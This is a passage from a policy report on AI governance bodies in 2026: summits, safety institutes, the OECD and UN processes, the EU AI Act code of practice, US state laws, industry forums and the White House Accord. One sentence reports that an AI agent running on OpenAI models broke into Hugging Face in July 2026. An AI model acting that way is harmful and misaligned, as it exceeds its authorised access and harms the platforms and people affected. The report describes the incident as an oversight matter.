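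Members disagree less than expected about which problems remain unsolved. Singapore's institute has written about how to test a complete product instead of the model alone. The French institute advises evaluators with little time or computing power to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

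Most of this is still safety work, though it is no longer called that. The guidance builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2, so the network is extending an established agency's work rather than competing with it. But the stated reasons have changed. The founding statement referred to minimising harm, whereas AISI now puts trust and adoption first. A member could measure only how useful models are and still be acting consistently with the network's new name. The next guidance will focus particularly on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and should show more clearly how much the members still care about danger.

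It is too early to say who uses the guidance. No regulator is known to require it. The British government has just raised the budget of the institute that coordinates the network. That is good protection for now, but the network could lose its secretariat if Britain lost interest.

### A G7 code in the OECD's hands

The G7 began the Hiroshima process, named after its 2023 summit in Japan, to agree on how companies should develop advanced AI. The resulting code of conduct came out on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code was vague, as CSIS pointed out, and it included no way to check whether companies followed it.

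The G7 asked the OECD to set up a way for companies to report. OECD staff turned the code into a questionnaire, tested it with companies in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. Companies describe how they look for risks, test models, respond to incidents and label AI-generated material. The OECD published the first set of about 20 completed questionnaires that April, from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, NEC and Fujitsu. Anyone can read and compare them on the OECD's website.

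The companies are supposed to update their answers every year, so the process has a regular deadline no matter which country chairs the G7. Canada made economic benefits the main theme of the G7 leaders' statement on AI in 2025, but the questionnaire remained in place. It is in a better position than the summits because a new G7 chair would have to persuade the other members to stop something that OECD staff already run.

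The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, however, and joining is voluntary. A company that answered in 2025 and never did so again would lose little except some goodwill. The public reports are useful to researchers and to competitors who want to see what is normal, but they are weak evidence of what happens inside a company.

### The UN enters with the widest membership

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and are to write a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss what to do, drawing partly on the panel's findings. The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay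 against.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended. Rösti spoke there for about forty governments that wanted companies, researchers and campaign groups to have a real part in the process. Switzerland, which hosts its own summit next June, would also like that summit to connect the various sets of rules with science and practical uses. It was therefore already lobbying inside a forum that deals with many of the same issues as its summit.

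Unlike the summits, the UN bodies have a legal basis, and removing them would require a General Assembly vote. But they rely on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions, and late payments from member states have forced the UN to cut posts. Their broad attendance is an advantage, but a text that 170 countries can accept will probably be even less substantive than the New Delhi declaration. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, opposed the panel. By contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman says in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

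### A report that could outlast its summit

The scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley is now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, leads it. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second in February 2026 before New Delhi. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition. Around 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have named people to an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers decide the content. The report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work, but doesn't recommend policies.

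The International AI Safety Report has an international mandate, but the British government commissioned it and still supports it. Its secretariat is in the AI Security Institute, so its main running cost is paid from the British science budget. No later summit host took over this role. The United States had an expert on the panel for the first full edition but did not back the second.

So the report has depended on the summits mostly for its publication dates and its audience. Two short updates also came out in October and November 2025, months away from any summit, because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The secretariat could therefore choose its own publication dates if the Swiss or the Emiratis showed no interest. The report would be in much more danger if a British minister stopped funding the secretariat.

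Another threat is that governments could decide one scientific report is enough. The UN panel will draw on the same limited group of specialists as Bengio's team and, like that team, is not supposed to tell governments what to do. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, technical and scientific organisations were the most likely to end through replacement or merger. The UN panel has the stronger claim to speak for all countries, but Bengio's team has a head start of more than two years, a narrower subject, and a secretariat in an institute that tests unreleased models.

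A merger would continue the report's work only if the UN panel covered dangerous capabilities in the same detail. The panel must also cover AI's effects on development, rights and the economy, so it might drop some of that detail. A third edition in time for Geneva would at least show that the report has kept its place despite the summit's change of subject.

### Did the United States and China meet again?

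American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second meeting followed. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts.

The Trump administration started AI talks with China again in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Within days, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House expected a session of the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,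 2026).

The leaders then saw each other at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had spoken of sharing testing methods and creating a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced something else. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

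The leaders' conversation was separate from the scheduled exchange. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the date of that exchange and says Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had chaired the September session. On 24 November, an opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the November meeting as upcoming. By early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that it had taken place. It may have gone ahead quietly, or the two governments may have postponed it.

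In October, 玉渊谭天, an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which expected officials at the November US-China talks to work on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asked whether the text defines an incident at all and who is at each end of the line. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the channel would be useful only if someone in Washington knew they had to call and someone in Beijing had the authority to accept the warning as true.

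The trade talks are an unusual place to hold the AI dialogue. They often bring together senior people from both sides, which would have helped the 2024 dialogue. But the two governments also argue about computer chips there. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips two days before the Shenzhen summit. On 1 December, Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reported the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that such rules were meant to suppress China's AI industry. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue would probably stop too, whatever its merits.

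### Where each one stood in December 2026

| Forum | Secretariat | Money | Recurring deadline | Product for others to use | Nearest established body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host's own officials | Host government | Next summit, June 2027 | Declarations | UN | Continue, with safety now a minor subject |
| Institutes' network | British institute as coordinator | Members pay their own costs | None fixed; last confirmed meeting July 2026 | Guidance for evaluators | NIST and the standards committees | Continues under a new name |
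| GPAI | OECD | OECD and member governments | OECD meetings | Experts' reports | OECD | Absorbed, name kept |
| Hiroshima reporting | OECD | OECD and contributing governments | Yearly update by companies | Companies' public answers | OECD | Continues with a permanent host |
| UN panel and Dialogue | UN staff | UN resources and voluntary contributions | Yearly report; next session May 2027 | Scientific summaries | Other UN agencies, such as the ITU | Active but very young |
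| US–China dialogue | Officials from the trade talks | The two governments | Exchange due November 2026 | None published | The trade talks | One confirmed session; the next unconfirmed |
| International AI Safety Report | British institute | Mainly Britain | So far, before each summit | The report and its updates | UN panel | Continues; no third edition yet |

None of these forums employs its own secretariat. Officials from governments, the OECD or the UN do the work, and their employers could reassign them. OECD staff are the hardest to reassign for political reasons because dozens of governments share control of the organisation, while the officials behind the US–China dialogue are the easiest because they answer to two leaders who could cancel it at short notice.

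Governments have also been much better at holding meetings on schedule than at delivering promised results on time. Four summits took place and a fifth has a venue, but the thresholds that ministers promised for the Paris summit never appeared. Forums that have to produce a document, such as a report, a questionnaire or guidance for testers, are easier to hold to account, because anyone can see whether the next edition comes out and whether it still covers the dangers described in the first.

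## What becomes of voluntary industry arrangements once laws and standards cover the same ground?

The Hiroshima questionnaire is one of several voluntary arrangements that AI companies joined when hardly any laws covered advanced models. The companies also made promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and signed a code of practice in the EU. Binding laws now cover much of the same subject matter in Europe and California, and New York's law will take effect in January 2027.

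When a law covers the same ground as a voluntary arrangement, companies may drop the arrangement because it only duplicates their legal duties. The regulator may also accept it as a way to comply, as the American nuclear regulator did with the industry institute's training scheme. Or companies may keep it for matters the law leaves open, such as warning a competitor about a security flaw. AI has at least a partial example of each outcome, though some of the AI companies' voluntary promises had weakened considerably before any law replaced them.

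### A code designed as a stopgap

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The main provision, the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

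These duties contain little detail about which tests engineers should run. In late 2023, negotiators added codes of practice to provide that detail, after France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation of the most general models. Neither national governments nor the European Parliament had proposed the codes.

Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write down the level of risk it will accept, test its models against that level, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. It also agrees to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

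Article 53 gives a developer several ways to show that it complies:

- It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published.
- It can follow a harmonised standard, which gives it a presumption of conformity for whatever duties the standard covers.
- It can convince the Commission that some other method is adequate.

The main legal difference between a standard and the code is that a standard gives a presumption of conformity, which the RGPD's *Article 40* also sets out for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. Its preamble describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity.

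The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to strengthen a code by formally approving it and giving it general validity throughout the EU. A recital of the original Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes that power. Now the Commission only has to assess whether a code covers the legal duties, publish its assessment and keep checking whether the code works. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone. The Omnibus preamble resolves this by allowing developers to rely on any code the Commission has found adequate, and both the Commission and the member states' AI Board have found this one adequate.

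It is less clear what happens when a standard covers only some of the duties. Suppose CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, publish one on technical documentation. Article 53 lets companies rely on the code "until" a standard is published, which, read literally, might end reliance on the whole code. But it would make little sense to discard the copyright chapter because of a standard that doesn't mention copyright. A company could probably still present the code as another adequate way to comply, so the word "until" may matter less than it seems.

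### Who has signed?

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The companies no longer listed were small, and some may never have offered a general-purpose model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are all still listed.

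Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. None of the best-known Chinese developers has signed either. These companies have the same legal duties as the signatories, but must explain to the AI Office how they meet those duties without the code. xAI must do the same for its transparency and copyright duties.

The EU's code for labelling AI-generated content attracted far more organisations. The European Commission listed more than 180 signatories when the labelling rules took effect in August 2026. Many more companies generate images or text than train large models, so the higher count doesn't show that the labelling code is more popular. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can write common rules itself, which gives the signatories a reason to keep the code adequate.

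### Late standards keep the code in use

CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In 2023, the Commission asked for the first AI standards by April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the European Union shows the deadline moving to August 2026, with the first standards expected in the second half of that year.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts, already active in the committee, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. According to CMS, a law firm, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable, because companies, unions and consumer groups are more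 likely to accept a standard if they have had a chance to debate it.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date when the first of these standards, EN 18286, took legal effect. The standard covers how a company organises its quality management, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission's request to the standards bodies also concerns these systems. The committee has therefore had little scope to start on a replacement for the code of practice, so the lack of one doesn't mean the committee is late.

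The delays have reduced that room. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, reports that in September 2025 the board overseeing the committee postponed new projects outside the Commission's request, even though it accepted that some of them met a market need. The Omnibus then added more work by requiring the Commission to also request standards for products that come under both the AI Act and older product laws, such as medical devices. Many of the same experts will probably have to write them.

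The first AI standard took more than three years from the original request to its citation in the Official Journal. If the European Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in early 2027 and they took as long, the code would remain the main way to comply until about 2030. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission must also review each published standard before citing it.

Lawmakers gave the late standards as a reason to postpone most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The code probably helped, since it gave companies guidance, but these duties had also been in force for a year already and applied to far fewer companies.

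### The AI Office starts to enforce the Act

The code's position changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission had adopted detailed procedures in July. The law firm Sorainen says they include access to models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use them. The AI Office can therefore demand the kind of access that the British and American institutes still have to request.

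The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI here means general-purpose AI, not the Global Partnership), Mätzler writes that the office expected developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The office asked developers of the most advanced models additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in these matters, so he has seen the process from their side. If he is right, the code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

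The code's role under the EU AI Act makes it much harder to drop. Of the AI Office's 145 staff, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. Without the code, they would have to work out what adequate risk management looks like for each company. Signatories would lose a route to compliance that they have already paid lawyers and engineers to follow. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting fines.

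The AI Office helped organise the drafting of the code, chairs a taskforce of its signatories and now investigates them. These roles keep it well informed, but could also make it reluctant to conclude that its own code is too weak. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. The EU also faces political pressure. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences.

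Uptake of the code doesn't show that it has prevented harm. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had signed the code almost a year earlier. No code could rule out every such incident, and the AI Office could not fine anyone at the time. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, was among the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early and to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

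### How far did companies keep their earlier promises?

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. They agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content. The companies stated in the text that they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

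*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of them got zero.

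The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, so a company with excellent security that kept it private would score badly. Several of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any available in mid-2023, which companies such as Adobe weren't trying to build. Still, a low score for disclosure is a real failing, because a promise is worth little to outsiders who can't check it.

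In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit the following February, and a few more joined later. Each framework was to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if it couldn't reduce them enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with such a policy in 2025, so most signatories published something.

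Companies were less strict about deadlines and follow-up. xAI had only a draft ready by the Paris deadline, promised a final version within three months and published it in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but took weeks to publish a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right.

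*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate or to say which capabilities would make them pause development.

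Some of these criteria are probably too strict for now, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of flights that let aviation engineers estimate the chance of an engine failure. But the 52% figure is still informative, because reaching it requires only what at least one company had already put in writing.

### What happened when governments changed?

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed no interest in following up on the commitments that companies had made to Biden. Weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would say so on the site. By their own wording, the commitments were still in effect because no federal law had replaced them. The Trump administration has since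 collected its own commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026.

The Paris summit treated the Seoul promises similarly, holding no formal review of the frameworks. Britain still hasn't carried out its plan to turn the promises into law.

Companies had hired people to write the Seoul frameworks and test models against them, and these people were still at work after politicians had turned to other issues. Legislators elsewhere could also point to a practice that the largest companies had already accepted. The frameworks have probably had more influence as a draft for laws elsewhere than as promises.

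### California and New York turn frameworks into duties

When California's legislators passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, they noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach.

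Such a developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model. It must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

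New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The state is putting a new AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That gives the office an established host with experienced investigators, though most of them know much less about AI than about lending.

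The American laws differ from the EU code, which is a common text that gives every signatory roughly the same obligations. California instead requires each company to follow a framework it wrote itself. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and protection of model weights, but lets the company decide how demanding its rules are. A company that promised in its framework to halt a dangerous project would therefore take a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework would avoid.

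An early dispute shows why the wording of a company's framework matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had certain other abilities, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about a company's reputation, but now the attorney general could take it up. Any company that followed the dispute therefore had a reason to edit its framework, and the edits might make the rules clearer or just easier to satisfy.

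Public notice of changes limits the second danger, because journalists and rivals can see when a company weakens a rule. Notice works only if somebody reads the new versions and the company cares about the reaction.

The state laws are not secure either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them. If either effort succeeded, the frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States. The largest developers would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act to sell their models in Europe.

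### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is a nonprofit with a small staff, funded by its members. The forum and several philanthropists also created an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers, which is small compared with what any member spends on developing models.

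The Forum publishes papers on subjects such as testing for biological risks, setting risk thresholds and using outside evaluators, which overlap heavily with the EU code and the Californian law. No regulator is known to have made one of the papers a requirement, but California's law now gives them an obvious route into regulation. It makes each company describe how it takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum is well placed to say what the industry's consensus is because its members include most of the leading developers, and doing so would give it considerable influence over a law that applies to those members.

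The Forum's other main activity is sharing information among its members. In March 2025 it announced that all of them had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A way round one company's safeguards may well work on a competitor's model, but the European and Californian laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to warn rivals. Companies also have to be careful not to break competition law when they exchange information, so a forum with lawyers and written rules is useful to them.

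Outsiders can't tell how much the members share, because the exchanges are confidential. But the agreement gives the Forum a function it would keep even if regulators took over everything else it writes about. If the authorities started passing incident reports on to other developers quickly, the Forum's members would need it less.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is older than the bodies founded in 2023 and has a broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. It has more than 100 partners, including universities, news organisations and campaign groups, and is funded by companies and charitable foundations. It has lasted through three changes of American president, more than any of those bodies has.

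In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on releasing AI models safely and a framework on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made or altered by AI. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the framework's first supporters and agreed to write case studies of how they applied it. The framework's section on disclosure largely overlaps with the EU's labelling rules of August 2026 and the code with over 180 signatories. In Europe, a company deciding how to label a video will now consult that code. The Partnership's advice on subjects such as consent and responsible uses is still useful because the law covers them less fully.

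In 2020 the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, took it over before any law covered the same ground and still runs it. Researchers and officials use the database as a source of cases. The Partnership could hand it over and continue operating because it had many other projects.

The Partnership's breadth leaves companies free to listen to other members and change nothing. Access Now, a digital rights group, joined to influence companies from inside. It left in 2020, saying it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed the attitudes of its corporate members. Companies' freedom not to change also makes membership undemanding, which has probably helped the Partnership last.

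| Arrangement | Law or standard on the same ground | What has become of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | AI Act; no harmonised standard for these models yet | The accepted way to comply |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No federal law; state laws cover part | Faded after the change of government |
| Seoul frameworks, 2024 | EU code; California's law; New York's from 2027 | Largely converted into legal duties |
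| Frontier Model Forum | EU code and state laws | Continues; sharing among rivals falls outside the laws |
| Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework | EU labelling rules and code | Partly replaced in Europe |

### Expertise or a way to delay regulation?

Defenders of industry bodies point out that companies know things regulators don't. Their engineers see a new model's failures months before anyone else, and they know which safeguards slow a product down too much for customers to accept. The 38 people in the AI Office's safety team can't reproduce that knowledge. Leading companies had already tried out the frameworks, thresholds and evaluations in the EU code's safety chapter. Without those experiments, the drafters would have had to guess what was practical.

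Critics answer that the same companies use voluntary arrangements to hold off stricter rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found in 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. It also complained that large developers had better access to the drafters of the EU code than civil society groups. Company experts normally hold a majority on technical committees because companies can afford to send people to years of meetings, and critics object to that advantage.

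Companies can use voluntary arrangements to seek relief from binding rules. In August 2025, while California's legislators were debating their bill, OpenAI urged the state's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Sparing companies duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but the federal agreements were voluntary and a company could leave them, so California would have been accepting a promise in place of a legal duty. Anthropic, another member of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the bill, so the industry doesn't always lobby as one.

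The best evidence on which side is right comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution records of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. At the time the programme had no outside audits and didn't expel members that fell behind, so a company could join for the reputation without cutting its pollution. The nuclear operators' institute worked better with the backing of a regulator that could shut down a plant.

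The Frontier Model Forum looks more like early Responsible Care, since it doesn't publish ratings of its members or publicly check whether they follow its papers. The EU code is closer to the nuclear arrangement now that the AI Office can demand access to a model and impose a fine. But an information request is the mildest of the office's powers, and a company deciding how seriously to take the code will care more about what the office does after an unsatisfactory answer.

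## How can one judge a new body while it is still young?

Most AI safety bodies are less than four years old. Their survival so far is poor evidence that they will last, because even weak bodies usually get through their first few years. One can judge them better by what they have acquired in that time, such as a legal role or a user who depends on their work.

### What three years of survival prove

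Suppose a body has a constant risk of ending each year, either 3% or 10%. At 3%, it has an even chance of lasting about 23 years, and at 10%, less than seven years. But it would probably last its first three years in either case, with a 91% chance (0.97³) at the lower risk and a 73% chance (0.90³) at the higher one.

Three years of survival favour the lower risk by only about 1.25 to 1 (91% divided by 73%). Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at about 56%. Reaching odds of 3 to 1 would take almost 15 years of survival, and reaching 10 to 1 would take about 31.

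A closure is much more informative than a year of survival. A body with a 10% annual risk of closing is more than three times as likely to close in a given year as one with a 3% risk. If several bodies have the same unknown risk, one closure is stronger evidence for the higher figure than three years of survival by five of them is for the lower.

Looking at more bodies helps only to a limited extent. If ten institutes have each run for two years and none has closed, the true closure rate could still be high. A rate of 14% a year would produce this result about one time in 20, and at that rate more than half of the institutes would close within five years. Real institutes are also not independent of one another. If the leading AI companies stopped sharing unreleased models, all the institutes that test them would be in trouble at once.

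Statisticians call a case "censored" when they stop observing it before the outcome is known, and nearly every AI safety body is still censored in this sense. For example, an institute that opened in November 2023 and was still running in December 2026 has lasted at least three years, but its full lifetime is unknown. Averaging only the bodies that have closed would make lifetimes look too short, because in a young field only short lives have had time to end. Counting every surviving body as a success would overstate how long bodies last. The usual solution is to count the years each body has been at risk of closing and treat the end date as unknown if it is still running.

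The calculation assumes a constant risk of closure, but international organisations were more likely to end in their second decade than in their first. Surviving the early years may therefore be even weaker evidence that a body will last than the calculation implies.

### Signs that appear early

A sign is useful if bodies that last show it much more often than bodies that fail. Suppose 60% of bodies that last have a regulator that relies on them by their third year, compared with 20% of those that fail. Finding such a regulator would triple the odds that a body will last, as much as nearly 15 years of survival would in the example above. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI bodies.

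The older cases suggest six signs to look for. The EU's education process, for instance, had its own budget line and permanent staff years before the strategy behind it ended.

| Sign | What counts as evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line outside the founding programme | Money in the host's regular budget after the first grant has ended | A law may authorise money that nobody provides, or the host may spend it on other work |
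| Permanent staff | Open-ended posts, and replacements for people who leave | Staff on loan can go back to their employers |
| Reference by another body | A law, contract or procedure that needs the newcomer's work | The mention may be a courtesy, or another office could easily fill the role |
| Recurring deadline | A repeated date that somebody else set and the body has met at least twice | A body can publish an empty report on time |
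| User who would lose by closure | Someone who pays for the work or has changed a decision because of it | Users may praise free work they wouldn't miss, or lack the power to save it |
| Survival of a change of government | Budget and main task intact a year after a government with other priorities took over | The new government may happen to agree with the old one, or keep only the name |

A legal reference or a committed user is better evidence that a young body will last than money or staff, because someone other than the founders has to decide that the body is worth relying on. Founders can provide money and staff themselves, so bodies that later fail often have both.

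One way to test a reference to a new body is to cross out the body's name and ask whether the procedure would still work. The nuclear insurer's conditions for cover would not have worked without the operators' institute. A memo that names a contact office would need only a different name.

The best time to check whether people use a new body's work is when that work stops. Members of Congress asked why the American centre for AI testing had stopped publishing its assessments, so at least a few people had noticed. It would be much stronger evidence of use if a purchasing office had to delay a contract because an assessment was missing.

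Adding up the signs to get a score would be a mistake, because a single law can create the budget, the posts and the deadline, and its repeal would remove all three. The signs also come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they will probably fit new cases less well. A fairer test is to write down a judgement before anyone knows the result. Two American arrangements from September 2026 are young enough for this, and the assessments of their prospects below are judgements rather than findings.

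### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also gives it the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to set up four layers of checks:

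- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the signatories also said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

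Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single way of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards. Until they agree, two of them could announce clean audits after very different checks.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the federal personnel office. All four already have demanding jobs, and Mint mentions no separate staff. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to write a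 report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It is also expected to look at how companies and agencies now report AI incidents.

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when task force members met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to have announced how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

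These dates will quickly show whether the companies are keeping their commitments, but none of them recurs. A company could fully meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for one review. The same meeting also covered recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, so officials may find the group useful for urgent questions outside the Accord, which would give them a reason to keep calling meetings.

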